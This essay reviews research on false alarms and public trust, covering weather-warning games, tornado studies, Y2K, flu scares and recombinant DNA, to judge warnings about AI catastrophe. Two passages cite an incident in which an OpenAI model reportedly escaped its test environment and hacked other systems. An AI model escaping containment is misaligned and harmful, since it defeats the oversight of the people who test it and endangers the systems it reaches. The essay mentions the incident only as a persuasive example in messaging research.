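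Stating the probability helped more than cutting false alarms. Among participants with the 20% threshold, those who saw the chance of freezing had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who saw only the advice, and their choices cost $991 a night instead of $1,050. Raising the threshold to 30% to cut false alarms, without showing the probability, produced a score of 1.10 and a cost of $1,033, but neither change was statistically significant. Bolton and Katok found a similar result in their fee-paying game. On this evidence, someone worried about crying wolf over AI would do better to state a probability with each warning than to give fewer warnings.

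### Missed events

The road-salting experiment could not separate the effects of false alarms and missed freezes, because every increase in the warning threshold reduced the first and increased the second. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, varied false and missed alarms separately in an online game with 2,000 UK residents. In each of ten seasons, participants had 500 points, which extreme weather would wipe out unless they had bought protection. They saw the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or higher, and stated the most they would pay for protection.

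One group received accurate forecasts, with false alarms and missed events each making up 13% of the first nine seasons. A second group had false alarms in 48% of those seasons, and a third had missed events in 47%. In the tenth season, everyone got accurate forecasts. After a warning, the group with a history of accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, the group with many false alarms offered 305, and the group with many missed events offered 349. Without a warning, the first two groups both offered 170 points and the third offered 202.

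False alarms made people respond less to warnings, and missed events made them more cautious whether or not they got a warning. Both effects were small. Participants lowered their offers after false alarms much less than the record justified. In the false-alarm group, extreme weather had followed only about 42% of warnings, compared with 75% in the accurate group. Someone relying only on that record, and caring only about average results, would have offered about 210 points in the false-alarm group and 370 in the accurate group. The actual gap between the groups was 25 points. The stated probabilities, which had a stronger effect on offers than either kind of error, probably kept people responsive.

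False alarms also had a longer-lasting effect than missed events. False alarms in the first three seasons reduced offers about as much as those in the last three, whereas recent missed events mattered more than early ones. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, LeClerc found that participants who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If AI warnings work the same way, which is a lot to infer from a ten-minute game, a harm that surprised experts would make people more willing to act, but only for a while, and they would remember false alarms for longer.

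### Forecasts that change

Forecasters who predict when AI will transform the world often revise their dates, as many did in the second half of 2025, and they may worry that this makes them look unreliable. Weather forecasters have the same worry. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022) describes a case from October 2016, when forecasters had predicted destructive winds in western Washington State for a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but this worry kept them from immediately downgrading the public forecast. Critics then attacked the forecast as a gross exaggeration.

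Burgeno ran four experiments on this problem, the first three with Joslyn. Participants saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, advised schools whether to close, learned how much snow fell and rated their trust. In the first experiment, 368 students did this for 24 storms. Some forecasts changed by an inch or two between Monday and Tuesday, and some Tuesday forecasts were two inches off.

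Changed forecasts reduced trust, but in all four experiments wrong forecasts usually reduced it more. People who saw a forecast change also expected a wider range of outcomes and chose to close schools more often. They seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty and become more careful.

By analogy, someone who forecast AGI for 2027 and now expects it in 2032 should lose less trust by saying so than by keeping the old date and being wrong. But the snow forecast changed only once before Wednesday's weather showed whether it was right, whereas an AGI forecaster can postpone the date many times without any such test. Burgeno and Joslyn cite research in which people expected a revised forecast to keep moving in the same direction, so an audience that has heard one postponement may already expect another.

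Burgeno's work also qualifies the advice to state probabilities. Half the students in the first experiment saw the chance of six inches or more of snow, but this did not increase their trust. The stated chances ranged from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow fell half the time whatever the stated chance, and Burgeno suspects that participants noticed. In the fourth experiment, which used data from real storms and reliable probabilities, seeing the probabilities improved decisions. A stated chance of AI catastrophe, which nobody can check in this way, may therefore do less to protect a warner's credibility.

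### Alarms in cars and factories

Designers of warning systems for drivers face the same trade-off, and their evidence is mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 46 young drivers dashcam clips that each contained a hazard, which they had to spot as fast as possible. A fifth of the clips had no beep, and in the rest a beep came slightly early, on time or slightly late. Drivers responded faster with a beep, by about 0.4 seconds when it came early.

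Song and Wolfe then added false alarms. Half the clips shown to a new group of 48 drivers had no hazard, and the beeps were right either 80% or 50% of the time. The beeps no longer helped drivers detect hazards faster, even at 80%. But hazards had also become half as common, which by itself gave drivers less reason to react to a beep, so the result may overstate the cry-wolf effect.

Other researchers have found no such effect. Song and Wolfe cite driving-simulator studies in which compliance was similar whatever the false alarm rate, and others in which drivers braked sooner with imperfect warnings than with none, even when more than a fifth of the warnings were false. They suggest that the number of false alarms explains part of the conflict, because drivers in several of the studies without an effect heard at most eight, while their own drivers heard at least twenty. Most people have probably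 noticed only a few AI warnings, so they are closer to the drivers who heard few false alarms.

People can also rely on alarms too much. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students inspect simulated factory products with the help of an alarm. The alarm was right 90% of the time for half of the students, which was better than they could do alone, and 70% of the time for the other half, which was worse. Students with the worse alarm kept using it, even when the screen showed them after each decision whether they had been right, although Wiczorek and Meyer had expected them to ignore it. Those with the better alarm relied on it too little. So people don't simply adjust their compliance to an alarm's record, and some will keep following a source after many false alarms.

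### Experiments on AI warnings

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to an AI warning after earlier ones have failed. Researchers have instead given people a single message and questioned them straight afterwards. This measures the effect of one warning on people whose trust may already have fallen.

The largest project of this kind tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks, others read five about immediate harms or benefits, and a control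 group read nothing.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no drop.

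Participants in the third experiment also considered catastrophe less likely than immediate harms, but they gave the two about the same score for impact if they happened. The cost–loss argument for acting on a small chance of extinction depends on extinction being an enormously greater loss. Either many people don't think it is, or a ten-point scale is too narrow to show that they do.

A boom makes powerful AI seem close, so the policy-window hypothesis would gain support if nearer dates made people want more regulation. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). Three groups each read a forecast that AI able to replace workers in many occupations would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read none. Taken together, the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment but had no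 effect on support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or introducing a universal basic income. Individually, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, and Menon and Zhang suggest it may have seemed more credible than the nearer dates (UC Merced, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). The experiment used only one short text, but it suggests that a boom does not create public demand for regulation just by bringing the expected date closer. Any policy window would then have to open some other way, for example through press coverage or pressure from organised groups.

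A warning's persuasiveness also depends on its subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children were the strongest. False alarms may not be the reason, since it may always have been hard to persuade people about extinction. A longer and more personal message can apparently persuade them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of human power was 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised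 their estimates, and 20% lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and there was no control group, so these results are weak evidence about the wider public.

There is less evidence on who should give the warning. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the design and raw data, but no results, from an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read a social media post about an AI risk. The post came from scientists, an AI company, the government, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system.

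The consultancy Engagious compared messengers less formally, in focus groups of American conservatives and liberals who turned dials to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people on both sides, most of whom had not heard of the incident. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to the versions at random, so the incident may not fully explain the change. Still, the result fits Birkland's view that visible harm moves people more than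 forecasts do.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one group that a named expert's prediction about AI had failed to come true by its stated date, tell a second group the same about a different expert, and tell a third group nothing. All three would then read a new warning from the first expert. If only the first group trusted the warning less than the third group did, the damage from a false alarm would be limited to the person who raised it. If the second group also trusted it less, the worried researchers Katja Grace describes would be right to fear that one person's mistake embarrasses everyone who shares the concern.

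### From ten-minute games to years of warnings

Even that experiment would compress a process that takes years into a few minutes. In the games, false alarms followed each other quickly and participants knew where each one came from. Someone who hears a few AI warnings over several years may forget them or who gave them. In this respect, the experiments probably exaggerate the cry-wolf effect.

In other respects, the road-salting game may understate the effect of false alarms, because its warnings were confirmed in ways that warnings of AI catastrophe are not. Even with the lowest threshold, a freeze followed 32% of the warnings, so participants regularly saw the advice turn out right. They also saw each night's temperature whether or not they had salted, so the prevention paradox did not arise.

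LeClerc reviews research in which people who learned about a rare risk through repeated experience judged it less likely than people who read a description of it. Years without a catastrophe could therefore make AI risk feel smaller even to someone who still trusts the people warning about it. The games here can't be used to test for this effect, because the event happened in about a third to a half of the rounds.

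The stakes were also only a few dollars or pounds, and nearly all the participants were students or members of online panels. An official who acts on a false alarm has more to lose than a student whose penalty for salting a dry road was $1,000 of imaginary money.

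## Field studies of repeated hazard warnings

Field studies avoid the low stakes of the laboratory games, since people who ignore a real tornado warning can die. But researchers can't assign false alarms to towns at random, so they have to compare places that also differ in other ways. Most of the studies concern tornadoes in the United States, where about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms. Researchers who have used the National Weather Service's records of how its warnings turned out disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

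### Deaths where warnings are often wrong

The best-known evidence of a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in places where recent warnings had more often been false. A one-standard-deviation rise in the local false alarm ratio, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on the version of the analysis.

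The same economists published a full regression covering 20,605 tornadoes a year later (Sutter and Simmons 2010, in *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*). For each tornado, they calculated what share of the tornado warnings issued in that state over the previous 12 months were false. They then estimated how the number of deaths varied with this share, controlling for factors that included the tornado's strength, path length and timing, how early the warning came, and the local population's density, income, age, education and use of mobile homes. A separate term for each year accounted for nationwide changes, such as the spread of the internet.

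In this kind of model, each influence multiplies the expected number of deaths. The coefficient on the false alarm ratio was 0.784 and the ratio's standard deviation was 11.7 percentage points, so a one-standard-deviation rise multiplies expected deaths by e^(0.784 × 0.117), or about 1.10. This 10% increase is below the range in the 2009 paper, though given the standard error it could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. The increase for injuries was 9%.

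A rise of 11.7 points would take the false-alarm ratio from 74%, the national figure in 2004, to 86%. The share of warnings that come true would fall by nearly half, from about one in four to one in seven. The same rise was associated with about a tenth more deaths. If false alarms caused those extra deaths, the cry-wolf effect is real but small, as it was in LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment.

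False alarms may not have caused all of the deaths that the regression links to them. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those accounted for half of the deaths, so a few disasters can distort the results. One result looks distorted in this way. Tornadoes that struck 16 to 20 minutes after a warning killed over 50% more people than similar tornadoes with no warning, which Sutter and Simmons attribute to a handful of exceptionally deadly storms. In 1987, for example, a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, 22 minutes after the warning, because residents were watching Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast it. The false alarm result could be partly due to similar accidents. However, false alarms are also linked to more injuries, and that result rests on more storms, since nearly 2,000 tornadoes injured someone. Simmons adds in *The Economic and Societal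 Impacts of Tornadoes* that six different definitions of the false alarm ratio all gave a significant effect, although repeating the analysis on the same tornadoes cannot rule out a coincidence among the deadliest.

Differences between places are harder to dismiss. The regression has no separate term for each state, so it partly compares states with one another. If hills and trees make tornadoes harder to forecast and harder to see coming, more people will die in those places even if nobody has lost trust in the warnings. A forecasting office that raises many false alarms may also write unclear warnings. Simmons and Sutter also had no data on who took shelter, so they inferred people's behaviour from the casualties.

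### What people did after a warning

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010 about 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, each within about a month of the event. They compared people's answers with their county's official false alarm ratio over about three years. Where the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

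A drop in compliance of that size could explain the extra deaths. Suppose half of the people in a tornado's path protect themselves, and doing so cuts their risk of death by 80%. If the odds of protecting oneself fall by 18%, the share who do so drops from 50% to 45%, and deaths rise by about 7%. The 2010 regression implies an 8% rise for the same ten points. The 50% and 80% figures are only illustrative.

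The 804 interviews are weaker evidence than a sample of that size would usually provide. Everyone in a county shares one official ratio, so the study effectively compares 17 places. The events ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, and Trainor and colleagues did not adjust for severity. They also included the year of the event when they calculated each county's ratio. If the event was itself a false alarm, the county would therefore tend to have a higher ratio and its residents would have less reason to shelter, whatever they thought of the forecasters. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the result.

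A larger project found no such link. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in summer 2016. In the average respondent's county, about 87% of tornado warnings over the previous five years had been false. Respondents in counties with higher false alarm ratios were no less likely to say they had acted on a warning. On average, respondents estimated the ratio at 39%, and their estimates had practically no correlation with the official records.

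Lim and colleagues even found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have protected themselves, with the odds rising by about 8% for each additional ten points on a 100-point scale. The wording of the questions may explain this. Respondents rated how frequent false alarms were, not what share of warnings were false, and someone who follows the weather closely may both remember more false alarms and shelter more often. Respondents who perceived more false alarms did not rate the alerts as less accurate, which suggests that the two ratings measured different things. People who rated the alerts as more accurate were more likely to act, consistent with the cry-wolf hypothesis.

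Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to study trust in the National Weather Service. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the agency less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. The researchers also compared people's impressions of errors with official records and found that these impressions partly reflected real experience. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether errors reduced trust or distrustful people noticed more errors. Trainor and colleagues also found that people who trusted their local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms.

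### Why the studies disagree

| Study | False alarms measured by | Response measured by | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official records | Deaths and injuries | More of both |
| Trainor and colleagues | Official records | Actions reported within about a month | Less protective action |
| Trainor and colleagues | Residents' impressions | Actions reported within about a month | No clear difference |
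| Lim and colleagues | Official records | Actions recalled from a past tornado | No clear difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Residents' impressions | Actions recalled from a past tornado | Slightly more protective action |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Residents' impressions of errors, including missed tornadoes | Intended response to a hypothetical warning | Less trust and, through it, less protective action |

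Part of the conflict arises because residents and forecasters count different things as false alarms. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them mentioned forecasters lying. About 7% thought of siren tests or malfunctions. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. *Thinking Outside the Polygon*, a study of two storm systems in Oklahoma in 2016, reports that people received warnings meant for somewhere else surprisingly often.

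Stated intentions are also hard to interpret. Lim and colleagues asked respondents how they would react after a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, and 44% said they would be more critical. Some people evidently expect to become both more obedient and more sceptical, so it is hard to predict from their answers what they would do when a siren sounds.

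These differences do not fully explain the conflicting results, because Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both compared official records with reported behaviour and still disagreed. Trainor and colleagues had the advantage of a shorter delay before their interviews, but Lim and colleagues covered far more places. The casualty regressions deserve the most weight because deaths do not depend on anyone's memory. They make a small cry-wolf effect more likely than none, but an effect large enough to make people ignore tornado warnings altogether would probably have shown up in the surveys.

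A small effect can still matter to forecasters. Simmons and Sutter calculated that the harm from additional false alarms is about as large as the benefit of earlier warnings, so the Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in order to warn earlier. Lim and colleagues found no clear harm from false alarms and advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt.

### Near misses and repeated evacuations

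Residents cannot be judging tornado warnings by whether a tornado hits their own home. Until October 2007 the Weather Service warned whole counties. According to Sutter and Simmons, a typical county struck by a tornado covers about 1,000 square miles, while the average tornado damages 0.3 square miles. Even a correct warning therefore left almost everyone who heard it unharmed. The warning areas used since then are about a quarter as large, still hundreds of times the area a tornado damages. If residents had counted a false alarm whenever no tornado hit their home, they would have put the false alarm ratio close to 100%, not 39%.

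People probably treat many false alarms as near misses. Lindsay Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that the official count of false alarms is too crude because it gives forecasters no credit for close calls, such as a tornado that forms just outside the warned area. A near miss shows people that the danger was real, so it need not damage the forecaster's credibility the way a warning on a calm day would. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London, concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning.

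Two hurricanes in 1996 tested this on a larger scale. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Bertha and then for Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) describes a survey of 271 residents of two South Carolina towns, which Dow and Susan Cutter conducted less than two weeks after Fran. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. The needless first evacuation evidently did not stop people from leaving again. But Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left for it if Bertha had not come first.

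Dow and Cutter also asked what residents would do if another hurricane approached. About a third would leave, 21% would stay and 48% said it would depend. Only a few of those who planned to stay mentioned earlier false alarms, and the largest group thought their homes were safe. Most of those who said it would depend wanted to know the storm's strength and path, and fewer than 2% mentioned an order from the governor or local officials.

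Dow reports that officials had lost credibility, although the survey did not measure their credibility before the storms. Between 15% and 18% of residents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. So people can distrust the officials who give the orders and still respond to the hazard if they have another source they believe. Measuring only trust in officials would have suggested a larger cry-wolf effect than the evacuations did.

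### Closing a volcano too often

Failing to warn of an eruption is especially dangerous at volcanoes that attract visitors. Eruptions killed 63 people at Ontake in Japan in 2014 and 22 at Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) asked whether it would have been worth closing such volcanoes whenever a machine-learning model detected worrying seismic signals. They applied the cost–loss approach to past records from five volcanoes.

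The Whakaari estimate assumed that each false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a catastrophic loss of $20 million. Catastrophic losses therefore average $4 million per missed eruption, as much as the cost of eight false alarms. With a fairly cautious warning threshold, the forecasts would have cut total costs by 36%. At Ontake, where a false alarm means little more than temporarily closing the trails and summit, forecasts would have cut losses by about 90% despite a false alarm ratio of about 98% (40 false alarms and only one eruption).

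These results do not justify issuing as many warnings as possible. The threshold that saved the most at Whakaari would have triggered fewer alerts than the cautious one, because the losses from frequent closures add up. The results are also retrospective, and at Ontake they rest on a single eruption. Most importantly for the cry-wolf hypothesis, Ardid and colleagues assume that officials and visitors would have responded to the fortieth alert as they did to the first. They support more precautionary thresholds only if authorities can maintain compliance and trust. Compliance is easier to maintain with a locked gate, which keeps hikers from the summit even if they have stopped believing the alerts.

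Ruapehu, a New Zealand volcano with ski fields, had only two minor eruptions during the study period, and neither hurt anyone. By the end of the record, the modelled cost of acting on forecasts had risen above the cost of doing nothing. Ardid and colleagues argue that the danger remained and that the quiet years reflected good timing and limited exposure, though someone looking back at that time would have called the precautions a waste.

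### From storms to AI

The people in these studies heard many warnings, most of them about separate events. Counties in Lim and colleagues' surveys averaged between two and three tornado warnings a year. Prominent warnings of an AI catastrophe are rarer and mostly concern the same possible event, so the public may hear them as one long warning and have less chance to tire of them. People may also keep heeding warnings when none has been confirmed. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, and the researchers found no sign that such records discouraged people from sheltering. But those respondents knew that tornadoes kill people elsewhere, while nobody has seen an AI catastrophe anywhere.

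Storm warnings also end. The average tornado warning in Sutter and Simmons's data lasted 41 minutes, after which residents could see that they were safe. Lim and colleagues found that when a warning turned out to be false, people felt much more relief and gratitude and were no angrier. An AI warning without a date never expires, so its audience gets no such relief and the warner has no clear occasion to explain what happened. Near misses might provide that occasion instead. The escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment, which Engagious used in its focus groups, could make warnings more believable, as a hurricane that passes nearby does. The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that the hurricane was real, but people can reasonably dispute whether an escaped model came anywhere near causing a catastrophe.

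The National Weather Service is a public agency with nothing to sell, whereas listeners may suspect the motives of people who warn about AI. If AI audiences resemble the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed, those who distrust an expert will tend to think the expert has raised more false alarms, regardless of the actual number.

Acting on a tornado warning costs little, about $9 per person for 41 minutes in a shelter at the average value of time that Sutter and Simmons used ($12.89 an hour). When a precaution is as expensive as delaying AI, even a small loss of trust might change a decision. A household can also shelter from a tornado on its own, but it cannot protect itself from an AI catastrophe, so much of the response has to come from governments, as with pandemic warnings. The hurricane and tornado researchers surveyed residents, and Ardid and colleagues assumed that officials would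 act. None of them measured whether an official who has ordered one needless evacuation hesitates to order the next, which is the closest parallel to a legislator deciding whether to act on another AI warning.

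## Earlier technology scares and what followed them

Governments have many times acted on warnings about new technologies, sometimes at enormous cost, and then had to explain why the predicted disaster had not happened. These episodes have no control groups and are far rarer than tornado warnings, but they involve officials, companies and legislators as well as the public, and several lasted for decades.

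People who consider AI warnings overblown often appeal to this history. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, published on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, Kitson (2026) wrote that every new technology brings some "unnecessary and overblown existential panic". If that were true, people would have a reason to discount AI warnings before hearing the arguments.

### The millennium bug

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. During the 1990s programmers and consultants, and later governments, warned that this could cut off power and water and bring down banks. Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had advised Heathrow Airport on the problem, said in a lecture at Gresham College that the world had about 7 billion embedded systems (small computers inside machines) in 1996. He reported that about 5% failed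 tests for the date change, as did 50% to 80% of the more sophisticated ones. Heathrow's managers told him they would have to close the airport if the lifts stopped.

Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K repairs range from $300 billion to $600 billion or more, according to Ambasna-Jones in *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*. The US Congress passed one law to encourage companies to share information and another to limit lawsuits over failures. Little broke when the year 2000 began. One error that did occur was in Italy, where a court clerk found that four mafia killers should apparently have left prison in January 1900.

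People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs explain why so little went wrong that night. The US Senate committee that had followed the preparations called its final report "Crisis Averted". Computer managers interviewed in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* also credited the repairs, though one recalled that about 70% of the concern had turned out to be unfounded. The best-known sceptic, Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, had once been so worried that the bug influenced his decision to buy a secluded house with a well. His department then tested the effects of the date change, and in December 1999 he published his conclusion that doing nothing would have made little difference. He told Ambasna-Jones that the press was not interested.

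Comparing countries is the closest available test of whether the repairs were needed. Italy had prepared much less than most and had no serious trouble. Defenders of the repairs, including IBM in a blog post on cybersecurity, reply that American patches to global systems also protected countries that had done little. This can explain only part of Italy's lack of trouble, because locally written programs needed local repairs. Most likely the fault was real and critical systems were worth fixing, but much of the spending on minor systems was wasted and the predictions of social collapse had little basis.

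The extravagant predictions hurt the people who had made modest ones. One person interviewed by CIO thought the public felt duped because "the world was predicting a disaster". Nobody seems to have measured whether people trusted later warnings less as a result. The episode had little effect on the law, since the two American acts dealt with a single date and created no permanent regulator.

### Influenza in 1976 and 2009

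Health agencies repeatedly warn of pandemics, so a cry-wolf effect should be easier to find there. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner describe a clear false alarm in the United States in 1976. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated and some died as a result of the campaign.

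In 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June. Governments ordered vaccine for much of their populations. Most cases turned out to be mild, and millions of doses went unused. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination in WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) describes one accusation that followed, that WHO had dropped severity from its guidelines on what counts as a pandemic just before declaring one. WHO denied the accusation.

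Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written a well-known study of the 1976 affair, chaired the official review. The Hindu reported that the reviewers judged WHO harshly but found no evidence that it had exaggerated the danger to enrich vaccine makers. The virus had looked severe in Mexico City, and nobody could tell until late summer how mild it was. In the preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Fineberg wrote that the world had been lucky and was still badly prepared for a severe pandemic. The 2009 declaration was technically correct, because a pandemic did happen, but the public had expected something much worse. Researchers led by the US disease-control agency later estimated that the pandemic killed between 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

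For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (2012), Bangerter, Krings and colleagues surveyed 602 people in French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009, around the start of the H1N1 outbreak, and again a year later. Trust had fallen in seven of the eight institutions they asked about, most of all in WHO, drug companies and medical organisations. It had also fallen in the food industry, which had no role in declaring the pandemic, so part of the decline may reflect a more general loss of trust.

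Many people in Britain were sceptical of the 2009 swine flu warnings before anyone could know how the pandemic would turn out. Rubin, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?*, analysed 39 telephone surveys of 42,420 people between May 2009 and February 2010. Overall, 55% agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about swine flu, and this view was common from the first weeks to the last. Disappointment with the 2009 warning cannot have caused the early doubts, although earlier scares, such as bird flu in 2005, might have. Sceptics were more likely than others to say they knew a lot about swine flu, but they got more factual questions wrong. They also trusted the Department of Health less and their family doctors more, much as coastal residents in South Carolina believed the Weather Channel over the governor.

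The strongest evidence comes from France. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used pharmacy records from a sample of about 805,000 people. Before the pandemic, seasonal flu vaccination had been rising in every risk group. In the season after it, uptake fell by 12% among people aged 65 and over, and by 13% to 25% among younger people for most of the chronic conditions studied. Five years later, uptake had recovered only in two groups, where it rose by about 40% when the health insurer started sending them vouchers for free vaccine.

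This looks like a cry-wolf effect that lasted for years, seen in what people did rather than in what they told an interviewer. That may not be the only cause, because the French vaccination campaign had been especially unpopular and some people feared the vaccine itself. The vouchers also show that making a precaution easier can outweigh the effect of lost trust.

It is harder to establish whether officials become more hesitant after a false alarm. In 2014 WHO did not declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an international emergency until 8 August, more than four months after Guinea had reported it. Some critics thought the agency was slow because of its experience with the mild 2009 pandemic. Emails that the Associated Press obtained gave other reasons, including fear of angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. Reform was also slow. Fineberg's committee had recommended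 an emergency fund, but five years after the pandemic Fineberg knew of no steps towards creating one, according to CIDRAP's *Fineberg*, a University of Minnesota report. WHO set one up in 2015, prompted by an Ebola outbreak that had killed more than 11,000 people.

### The warning that biologists took back

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them became alarmed about the experiments they were planning, such as putting genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium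 with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

Alarm about recombinant DNA spread beyond the laboratories. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, none of which passed. By 1977 many of the scientists were saying that they had overestimated the danger. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into gut bacteria and found that mice exposed to the bacteria hardly ever caught the virus. NIH began relaxing its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA.

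The scientists who raised the alarm kept their standing. Berg won a Nobel Prize in 1980, and in 2015 he and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, joined a call for restraint in editing human embryos. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up their own principles. James Watson, another signatory of the 1974 letter, came to regret signing it, but most biologists remember the episode as a success.

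A warning can therefore turn out to be exaggerated without discrediting anyone, at least when the people who gave it say what evidence would change their minds and then change them in public. But the historian Susan Wright has argued that politics helped shrink the official estimate of the risk. In her account, biomedical researchers who wanted the rules lifted dominated the key meetings and concentrated more on epidemics than on hazards to laboratory workers. The case was also easy, since a few years of experiments could test the main fears and a single agency controlled much of the money. AI companies can test whether a model helps people make weapons, but no comparable experiment shows whether people could control a far more capable system.

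### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Fear of nuclear power lasted much longer. By the mid-1970s campaigners and some engineers were warning of a serious reactor accident. In March 1979 part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. An official US study in 1975 had estimated the chance of an accident like this at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year, a range so wide that both sides of the debate could cite it. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have not clearly linked it to any deaths. The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and experts working with the United Nations expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed.

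The people who had warned of serious nuclear accidents were right that they would happen. But their critics point out that coal smoke kills far more people than reactors do, so a country that replaces nuclear power with coal may be worse off.

The accidents had lasting political effects. US regulators tightened operator training and emergency planning after Three Mile Island. Swedes voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power, although Sweden later abandoned the phase-out. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had shut its last plant by 1990. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

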